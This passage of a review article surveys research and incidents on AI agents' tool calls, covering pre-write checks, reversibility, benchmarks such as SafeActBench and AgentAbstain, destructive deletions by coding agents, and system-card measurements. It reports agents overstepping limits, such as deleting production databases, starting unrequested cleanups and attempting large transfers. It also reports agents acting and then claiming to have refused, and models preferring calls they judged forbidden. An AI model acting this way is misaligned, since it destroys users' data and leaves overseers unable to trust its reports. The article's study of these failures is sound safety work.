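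With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, rehearsal used between 1.7 and 6 times as many tokens. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave writes and destructive tools to future work, although rehearsal would be most valuable for these calls.

### What agents do with a perfect simulator

An inaccurate world model can't fully explain weak results like these. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were never wrong. At each step, the agents chose whether to simulate an action or carry it out. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, pushing boxes to their targets, finding a place in a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. One wrong move can end the lake game or make the box puzzle unsolvable.

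| Model | Runs that used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

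Six of the nine models did worse with access to perfect predictions. GPT-5 did benefit where mistakes were irreversible, rising from 77% to 89% on the lake task and from 6% to 14% on the box task. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

Agents used the simulator least in a separate test with questions about images. Five of the nine models consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. This low use is weaker evidence of a fault, because the simulator was a video generator that could be wrong. Access to it also changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Across the study, agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

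Qian and colleagues argue that agents are mainly limited by "foresight governance", their ability to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and judge when to act on it. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured and took a plausible result as confirmation. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often. This fits the explanation, but agents may also have called the simulator more in harder situations.

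The tests gave little support to other possible explanations. A better video generator changed accuracy on the image questions by at most one point, and a prompt that encouraged simulation barely changed how often the models used it. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 good examples raised its success on the lake from 45% to 48% but didn't help on an unfamiliar set of questions. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents simulate several alternatives and compare them. DyMo does this with a fixed rule instead of leaving the model to choose whether to use a prediction and how to interpret it.

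None of the nine models is recent. Only the two GPT-5 models gained on average from having a simulator, so current models may well make better use of one.

### Reading the records before a write

Many failed writes contradict something the agent could have looked up. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated everyday apps. In 11 runs, the agent never obtained the information the write required. In another 10, the agent had the information in its history but overlooked it.

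In their main example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing, so an agent that simply places the order buys those as well. ACCORD is meant to prevent this by adding a second agent that can only read:

1. The harness lists all the calls that write. In AppWorld it takes this from the type of web request each call makes, and elsewhere a language model can classify the calls from their descriptions.
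2. When the main agent proposes a write, the harness pauses it and passes the proposal, the history and the user's request to the second agent.
3. The second agent picks out every explicit condition in the request, such as a recipient or an amount. It checks each against the history, and makes new reads for anything the history doesn't settle.
4. It then approves or rejects the write. A rejection comes with evidence or with reads for the main agent to make, but no opinion, and the main agent proposes a new call.

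The main agent's prompt also tells it to explore the apps early and to inspect real content instead of guessing. Together, these changes raised the share of tasks completed for all three models:

| Model | Ordinary tasks, before | With ACCORD | Harder tasks, before | With ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
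| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

Much of this gain came from the prompt. With the prompt alone, GPT-5-mini completed 72.0% of the ordinary tasks and 60.4% of the harder ones. Adding the second agent raised those rates by only 6 and 2 percentage points, so a developer could get most of the benefit from the added instructions alone.

The timing of the reads also mattered. Telling the agent only to explore at the start lowered its score on ordinary tasks slightly, to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the agent doesn't yet know which write it will make and early findings get buried in a long history. When GPT-5-mini criticised and revised its own proposed writes without looking anything up, it completed 60.1% of the ordinary tasks, which was also less than with no check.

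ACCORD needs more reads and more model calls. By the tenth write on ordinary tasks, agents had made about 40 reads on average, compared with 24 without it. Jiang and colleagues say token use rises but don't give a figure.

The check is also a weak barrier against harmful calls. The second agent is instructed to approve a write if it can't tell whether the write is correct, and after a set number of rejections the harness runs writes regardless of the verdict. These choices keep the agent from getting stuck, but a company that cared more about preventing a wrong payment would want the opposite defaults. The records can also change between the check and the write, for instance if a bank transfer arrives in those few seconds.

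### Checking a command against the installed program

Some checks need no second model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a checker that examines a command-line instruction before it runs. It checks the syntax with the command line's own parser, checks that the named program exists on the machine, and looks for each option in that program's help text, because options differ between versions.

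Althoubi tested this on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, covering 482 programs. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from real options the software had failed to extract from the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous style of option reduced the false alarm rate to 7% without missing any more errors. The syntax and existence checks raised no false alarms on these commands, so Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail those checks and only warning when the option check fails. A check typically took 2.55 milliseconds, though reading a program's help text for the first time could take a few seconds.

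The benefit for real agents is uncertain, because Althoubi created the invalid commands artificially. A small sample of 42 commands from a Claude model contained no invalid ones. Most invalid commands would have produced an error message anyway, so catching them early mainly avoids a failed call.

Edits to files are more dangerous because they can go wrong without an error. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and someone has since added a line above them, the edit overwrites the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made such edits silently corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text they were replacing never did so, because software can refuse an edit when the quoted text is missing or appears more than once. The software checks this as it writes, so the file can't change between the check and the edit.

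These checks can show that a command is valid, but not that it is a good idea. For example, a correctly written command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

### When each strategy can work

The invoice example has several facts that an agent might not know, and reads and predictions don't help with the same ones:

| What the agent doesn't know | Can a read settle it before the call? | Can a prediction help? |
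|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1042 is still a draft | Yes | Only by guessing |
| The customer has already paid by bank transfer | Yes, if the agent can see the bank account | Only by estimating how often this happens |
| Marking the invoice paid also emails a receipt | Only if the agent can read the system's settings | Yes, if the world model has learned this rule |
| The bank will decline the charge in an hour | No | Only by giving a probability |

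An agent following the expected-value rule should check first when a read can settle the question. Charging the card immediately had a value of −5.5 in the earlier calculation. If the agent first checks for a bank transfer and charges the card only if there isn't one, the value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, minus a small amount for the read.

ACCORD's gains are much larger than those from previewing office software, but the comparison favors reading over previewing because AppWorld's tasks mostly depend on facts that an agent can look up, such as the contents of a cart. They don't test for hidden workflows like those in World of Workflows, which an agent could not have discovered by reading the user and asset records.

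For effects like these, the most promising approach is for agents to read the rules before predicting. Nair and colleagues' models predicted much more accurately when they did this. It is still unknown whether agents that predict better in this way also break fewer rules.

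## Do agents hold back from calls that cannot be undone?

Checking the records before every write would make an agent slow, and the check matters more when the write cannot be undone. Someone can correct an invoice that an agent gave the wrong status, but nobody can take back a receipt it emailed to the wrong customer. An agent that took this into account would read more records, and ask the user more often, before sending an email than before changing a status.

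### Degrees of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. The examples here adapt the classes to the invoice job:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Look up invoice 1042 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact previous state back | Edit a private note after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
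| R2, compensable | A further call that reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | Charge a card that the company can refund | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Remove a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Email a receipt | Never act without authorisation |

A refund is an example of compensation, a later call meant to cancel an earlier effect. It doesn't restore the previous state exactly, since the company may lose a fee and the customer may be without £240 for a few days. Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the complete earlier state, the agent has permission to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post doesn't meet the last condition if anyone has read it.

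The class often depends on the state as well as on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with real tools:

- **Git commits.** Git records versions of a project, and each saved set of changes is a commit. Undoing an agent's commit normally restored everything they measured. But when a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the same undo command removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's.
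- **Database tables.** Creating a table and then deleting it usually left the database as it was. If someone had added a row in between, deleting the table destroyed the row.
- **Browser tabs.** Reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

In the Git and database cases, the undo became dangerous because of what other people did after the agent's call. An agent can't know this in advance, so it would have to check again before undoing anything.

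MCP's hints can't express these distinctions. When Waghmare and Sufi used the hints to classify 481 tools, 118 got a different class from the one in their own registry. None were classed as R2, because the hints don't cover compensation. If a harness required approval for calls classed R2 or higher, the difference would change whether 61 of the tools needed it.

The registry's labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with 75. Sufi rated most of the others higher than the registry did, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change. The classification also doesn't count incidental notifications, so `mark_invoice_paid` could be labeled restorable even at a company where it emails the customer.

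### Evidence before action

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents find out what they need to know before they write. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in customer service, IT operations, law and finance, research, smart homes and healthcare. It covers writes in general, such as refunds and updated records, and not only irreversible ones. The cases follow five protocols:

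| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | Allow, block or defer an action that someone else proposes |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Establish why no write is appropriate, and make none |
| Single action | 131 | Gather all the required evidence, then make exactly one correct write |
| Linear workflow | 132 | Make two or more writes in order, with evidence for each |
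| Branching workflow | 132 | Make several writes in any order that respects their dependencies |

Suppose a customer wants a refund for charge C2, which looks like a duplicate. The agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and how much it was. The benchmark checks this with an evidence ledger:

1. Each case has a list of required facts for every write, which the agent can't see.
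2. When the agent reads a record, the ledger stores the facts together with their source and the item they describe. Reading that charge C1 was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are the same.
3. When the agent writes, the software checks that every required fact is already in the ledger and that the tool, target and arguments are correct.

If R(a) is the set of facts required for an action a, the rule is:

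a is supported ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

A correct run includes about six or seven specific reads on average, and up to 17. An agent that refunds the right charge without making those reads fails the case.

Lin and colleagues ran five models, each in the harness associated with it and in a shared one called Inspect. The table shows the percentage of cases passed, averaged over three runs:

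| Model | Harness | Static judgement | Non-action | Single action | Linear | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Inspect | 96.5 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspect | 94.2 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
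| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Inspect | 83.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Inspect | 94.2 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Inspect | 77.9 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code judged 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the cases where it had to investigate and make a single write itself.

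Most of its failures on single actions came from writing too soon. In 38.8% of the runs in which it tried to write, it did so before it had all the required evidence. Across the ten pairs of model and harness, this figure ranged from 37% to 67%. Once agents had all the evidence, they nearly always made the correct write. Opus 5 did so every time in both harnesses, and every other pair did so at least 93% of the time, except DeepSeek's model in Inspect, at 83%.

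When no write was appropriate, agents usually failed by stopping too early. Opus 5 in Claude Code failed 36.6% of these cases. In 34.9% of the cases, it made no write but stopped before finding out why none was appropriate, and in less than 2% it made a wrong write or some other mistake. The other pairs made such mistakes in between 3% and 18% of cases. A low score on this protocol therefore mostly reflects incomplete investigation, which does much less harm than a wrong payment.

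### How large is the gap between judging and acting?

The drop from 97.7% to 60.3% has several causes. The two protocols use different cases, and only the static one supplies the evidence. To rule out the difference in cases, Lin and colleagues gave three pairs the same 100 single-action cases in both static and interactive form. Static accuracy was 95 to 99%, while interactive success was 28 to 52%.

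The gap nearly disappeared in another comparison, which scored agents only on whether they correctly chose to allow, block or defer a proposed action. For the same action, agents received the evidence in the static form of the test and had to find it themselves in the other. Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex were each only 5.1 points more accurate in the static form. GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better when it had to find the evidence, although many of its static answers were in an invalid format.

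This suggests that agents often reach the right decision without every required read, and that the main benchmark's strict rule counts many of these decisions as failures. A refund issued before all the required reads may well be correct, but the score doesn't separate lucky writes from wrong ones. The strict rule makes most sense for destructive calls, since an agent that skips a check will sometimes be wrong and won't know when. The rule also depends on a sensible list of required facts. In a review of 120 cases, two people agreed 93% of the time on whether a fact was necessary.

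A further experiment shows that acting early can be harmful. Lin and colleagues ran DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models in their own harnesses on 43 single-action cases, making one decisive record unavailable in each. The agents still acted in 47 to 53% of the cases. Changing a record to contradict the action, which was possible in 22 cases, had a stronger effect, lowering the share of runs with a write by 55 to 70 percentage points.

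Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. They held back most when a user said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. Perhaps the claim drew their attention to the missing record. Lin and colleagues didn't run this experiment on Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When one write depends on another

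In the multi-step cases, a write may need the output of an earlier write. For example, if a refund returns the number R42, the message to the customer must contain R42. If a tool's reply doesn't confirm that a change took effect, the agent must read the current state before it continues.

Opus 5 passed about as many of these workflow cases as single-action ones. GLM-5.2 in ZCode passed 12% of linear workflows, compared with 32% of single actions. It reached at least one write without the required evidence in four out of five linear runs. Opus 5 in Claude Code did so in 36% of linear runs and 24% of branching ones.

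Workflows can also fail after the agent has changed something. Opus 5 in Claude Code made at least one write and then failed the case in 27% of linear runs and 17% of branching runs. Across all ten pairs, this happened in 10% to 33% of runs. Such a failure can be worse than doing nothing, for instance if the agent cancels a flight before checking that it can book another.

### Stopping when something is wrong

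The flight example comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool, or two records that contradict each other. The agent should do the job in one version, but in the other the detail makes the job wrong, risky or impossible, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

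Liu and colleagues tested 17 models in four harnesses:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at completing tasks and Opus 4.7 was better at holding back. Opus 4.7 was also the only model that held back correctly more often than it acted correctly.

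About half of the pairs call for a write, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest call only for information. On average, agents were no more careful when they were about to change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that called for a write and 61.8% of those that didn't. Their refusal rates were also similar, at 63% and 62%.

In 59.9% of the runs where they should have held back, the agents did so and told the user. In another 17.8% they held back without clearly saying so, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed. In 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), they acted and then claimed to have refused, which gives the user no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of its runs on tasks that called for a write, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

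In some of these failures, the agent noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. But in 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged during the run, the agent carried on after a tool's reply had revealed it. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

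A language model generated the tasks and another judged the agents' replies. However, three people checked 100 pairs, and each considered at least 94% of them well designed. The newest models tested, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the latest.

### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

An agent might go ahead with a call because it fails to recognise a problem, or because recognising the problem has too little influence on what it does. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the second cause in three open models. For each scenario, they had the model judge whether a policy allowed a tool call and, separately, choose the next call. They focused on 60 scenarios in which the call would work but the policy forbade it.

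They measured preference from the probabilities that the model gave to each call:

m = ℓ(forbidden call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative call)

Here ℓ is a call's length-adjusted log probability, and the sum is over all the alternatives. A higher m means a stronger preference for the forbidden call. In all 60 scenarios, Gemma 3 27B judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 scenarios and Qwen3-32B in 16.

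The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action. A probe trained on their activations during judgement could also distinguish allowed from forbidden calls during the choice, though not perfectly. Chen and colleagues then altered the activations to push each model's judgement towards "block". This changed the judgement strongly, but it shifted the preferred call only 1 to 4% as much as a change designed to influence the choice directly.

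In contrast, putting the word "BLOCK" in the prompt strongly shifted the models' choices. A harness could therefore ask for a judgement first and then show it to the model as text, which may work better than relying on the model's unstated judgement. The three models in this study are small, date from 2025, and didn't carry out any calls, so the counts are not a failure rate for current agents.

### What happened in real incidents

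In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that a single call to the hosting service Railway deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had run into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

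The agent apparently assumed that it could safely delete the volume, but the volume held the live data and the recent backups. It was able to delete the volume because it had found an access token that the company had created for managing web domains. Crane says nobody at the company knew the token could also delete volumes. Railway made the loss worse by keeping the backups inside the volume they were supposed to protect, though it did mention this in its documentation. The company eventually recovered the data. The agent also wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, but as The Verge points out, a chatbot's account of its own behaviour should be treated with scepticism.

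In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that the model had usually tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent apparently treated `$HOME` as the temporary folder when it still meant the real one. A command line replaces `$HOME` with its current value, so the same command can delete either temporary files or the user's own files.

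Sottiaux said the deletions were most common when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files it can change). *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) found no reported deletion with the sandbox on. OpenAI called the problem extremely rare and promised extra safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

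Agents have also deleted files through errors that did not involve `$HOME`. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that, according to developer Joey Kudish, the model finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup nobody had asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a second agent, which started deleting files from the home folder. Kudish recovered the files from backups. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes an incident in which a misplaced backslash made a script meant to remove temporary Python folders erase a Reddit user's drive.

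In all of these cases, the agent presumably understood that the call would delete something but was mistaken about what. Labeling the tool as destructive wouldn't have corrected this, but listing the contents of the folder or volume first might have. SafeActBench tests for the same kind of mistake by checking whether the evidence concerns the right item.

### What developers measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made while the models were working. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. On a test of this behavior, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88, according to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI.

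OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of mistakes. Its tests place models in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes likely, though every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which requires the model to ask the user before certain actions, such as purchases.

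| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. This fits the earlier suggestion that models need a rule about confirming, not just a label on the tool. OpenAI trained Astra to follow such policies, so a rule might do less for a model without this training. The policy also made much less difference to Astra, which was already more careful.

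GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate of destructive actions in these tests is compatible with users' reports that it deleted files, because the tests use email, browsers and similar applications, while the deletions happened on the command line. Preserving a user's edits also requires a different skill from getting a file path right. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence about a mistake that the test doesn't include.

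OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a language model to simulate the tools' replies. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 740) and 34 with Astra (about one in 1,600). Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra was still flagged less often in the tasks where neither model showed such signs.

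Anthropic runs similar tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, in hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview had a destructive behaviour rate of 18 to 25% in Claude Code, compared with 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6. The test starts with part of the model's output already written, so these rates don't indicate how often the models destroy data in ordinary use.

### The cost of asking too often

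An agent could avoid most of these mistakes by asking before every write, but it would interrupt its users often. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often by replaying 1,209 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which involved an attack. Asking before every write would have interrupted users 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 118 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an interruption.

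Asking users only about the most serious calls would have reduced the interruptions to 1,087. But in 29 other runs, in which an attacker had manipulated the agent, this rule would have stopped only 9 of the attackers' actions, while asking about every write would have stopped 18. The replay can't show whether users would have answered the questions sensibly.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat caution. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard penalises an agent that stops to ask. AgentAbstain rewards asking only when something is wrong, and SafeActBench fails an agent that stops before it has investigated. On single actions, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of its runs in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. But it failed to act in 37% of runs in Inspect, compared with 1% in ZCode, so its success rate was nearly the same in both.

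Frequent approval requests can also weaken protection, because people who have to approve many harmless calls may stop reading the requests or give the agent full access to avoid being asked. Most of the users who lost files to GPT-5.6 had chosen full access, although nobody seems to have studied how often they did so to avoid interruptions.

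## How do errors build up when tool calls are chained?

An agent that asks its user less often has to get more calls right on its own, and a small chance of error in each call adds up over a whole job. Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and a single failure spoils the job. A chain of n calls then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success per call | 5 calls | 13 calls | 50 calls |
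|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 51% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

Jobs in World of Workflows, a business software benchmark, take about 13 calls, so an agent that gets each call right 95% of the time would fail about half of the jobs.

Repairing mistakes makes chained calls much more reliable. If an agent gets 5% of calls wrong but catches and repairs 80% of those mistakes, 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of calls stay wrong, and the chance that all 13 calls in a chain end up right rises from 51% to 88%. This assumes that each repair fully undoes the mistake. If an agent emails a receipt to the wrong customer and then sends it to the right one, the wrong customer still has the receipt.

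Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest chain that still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each call succeeds 99% of the time, an agent can make about 69 calls before its chance of completing all of them without error falls to one half. At 99.9%, it can make about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single calls can therefore make it feasible for an agent to do jobs ten times as long.

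The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use it only to build intuition, because accuracy was not constant in their own experiments.

### Repeated attempts are not independent

The same multiplication applies when an agent has to do one task many times. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If the agent succeeds at task i with probability qᵢ on each attempt, pass^k is the average of qᵢᵏ over all tasks.

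Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at the other half 50% of the time. Its average success rate is 75%. If every task had that same 75% chance, four attempts in a row would all succeed 0.75⁴ = 32% of the time. The true figure is

pass^4 = ½ × 1⁴ + ½ × 0.5⁴ = 53%

For a given mean success rate, variation between tasks raises pass^k, because the average of the powers is never lower than the power of the average. The company using this agent needs to know which tasks are safe to delegate, and the average doesn't show that half of them are, while the other half succeed only about 50% of the time.

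Real agents look more like this example than like the independent model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its pass^4 is about 35%, compared with 6% for an agent with an even chance on every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar result for METR's data as a whole. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas independence would predict about 60%.

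Single-run scores overstate the reliability of an agent that has to succeed repeatedly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, found that the overestimate is 20 to 40%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, uses four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: consistency across identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). The paper argues that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, so each dimension needs its own test. For example, an agent that fails the same third of its tasks every time is consistent, and a user can plan around its failures.

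### Half-lives and time horizons

Most of the evidence on longer tasks measures length in human working time rather than tool calls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

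Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task. The 50% horizon T₅₀ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The agent's 80% horizon, meaning the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

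Ord gave a simple reason why this might hold. If a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole, and agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes, success falls exponentially with length. The measured 80% horizons were shorter than the model predicts, though:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
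| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Given how well agents do on long tasks, they fail more often on short ones than a constant failure rate implies.

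One reading is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Ord adopted this view in 2026, and Zhao quotes the conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. About 63% of runs survive the first ten minutes, and 75% of those survive the next ten. The overall failure rate falls because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed, even though the rate on each task stays constant.

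Zhao proves that, under a standard model of varying difficulty, a curve like METR's is compatible with a failure rate that rises or stays constant during each task, and usually with one that falls, so the curve alone can't show how the rate changes. Repeated runs of the same task add some information. When Zhao reanalysed METR's runs, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate, and several pointed to a rising one for the strongest models. That conclusion requires the first hour of a long task to be as hard as a task that takes an hour, which METR's data can't show.

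Horizons have grown greatly since these models came out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. How long a task such models can complete dependably depends heavily on the curve that describes how success rates fall as tasks get longer. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With METR's type of curve and an 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% one, it would be 99% reliable only up to about 8 minutes.

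Nobody has measured either figure. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get clearly harder as it rises outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant risk per human minute can't fit that pattern. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible systematic errors in these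 times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time.

Ordinary work may be harder than any of these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI published for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of this gap is uncertain because Naam derived the estimates from a general capability score instead of measuring the same models on METR's tasks, and because some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. But METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

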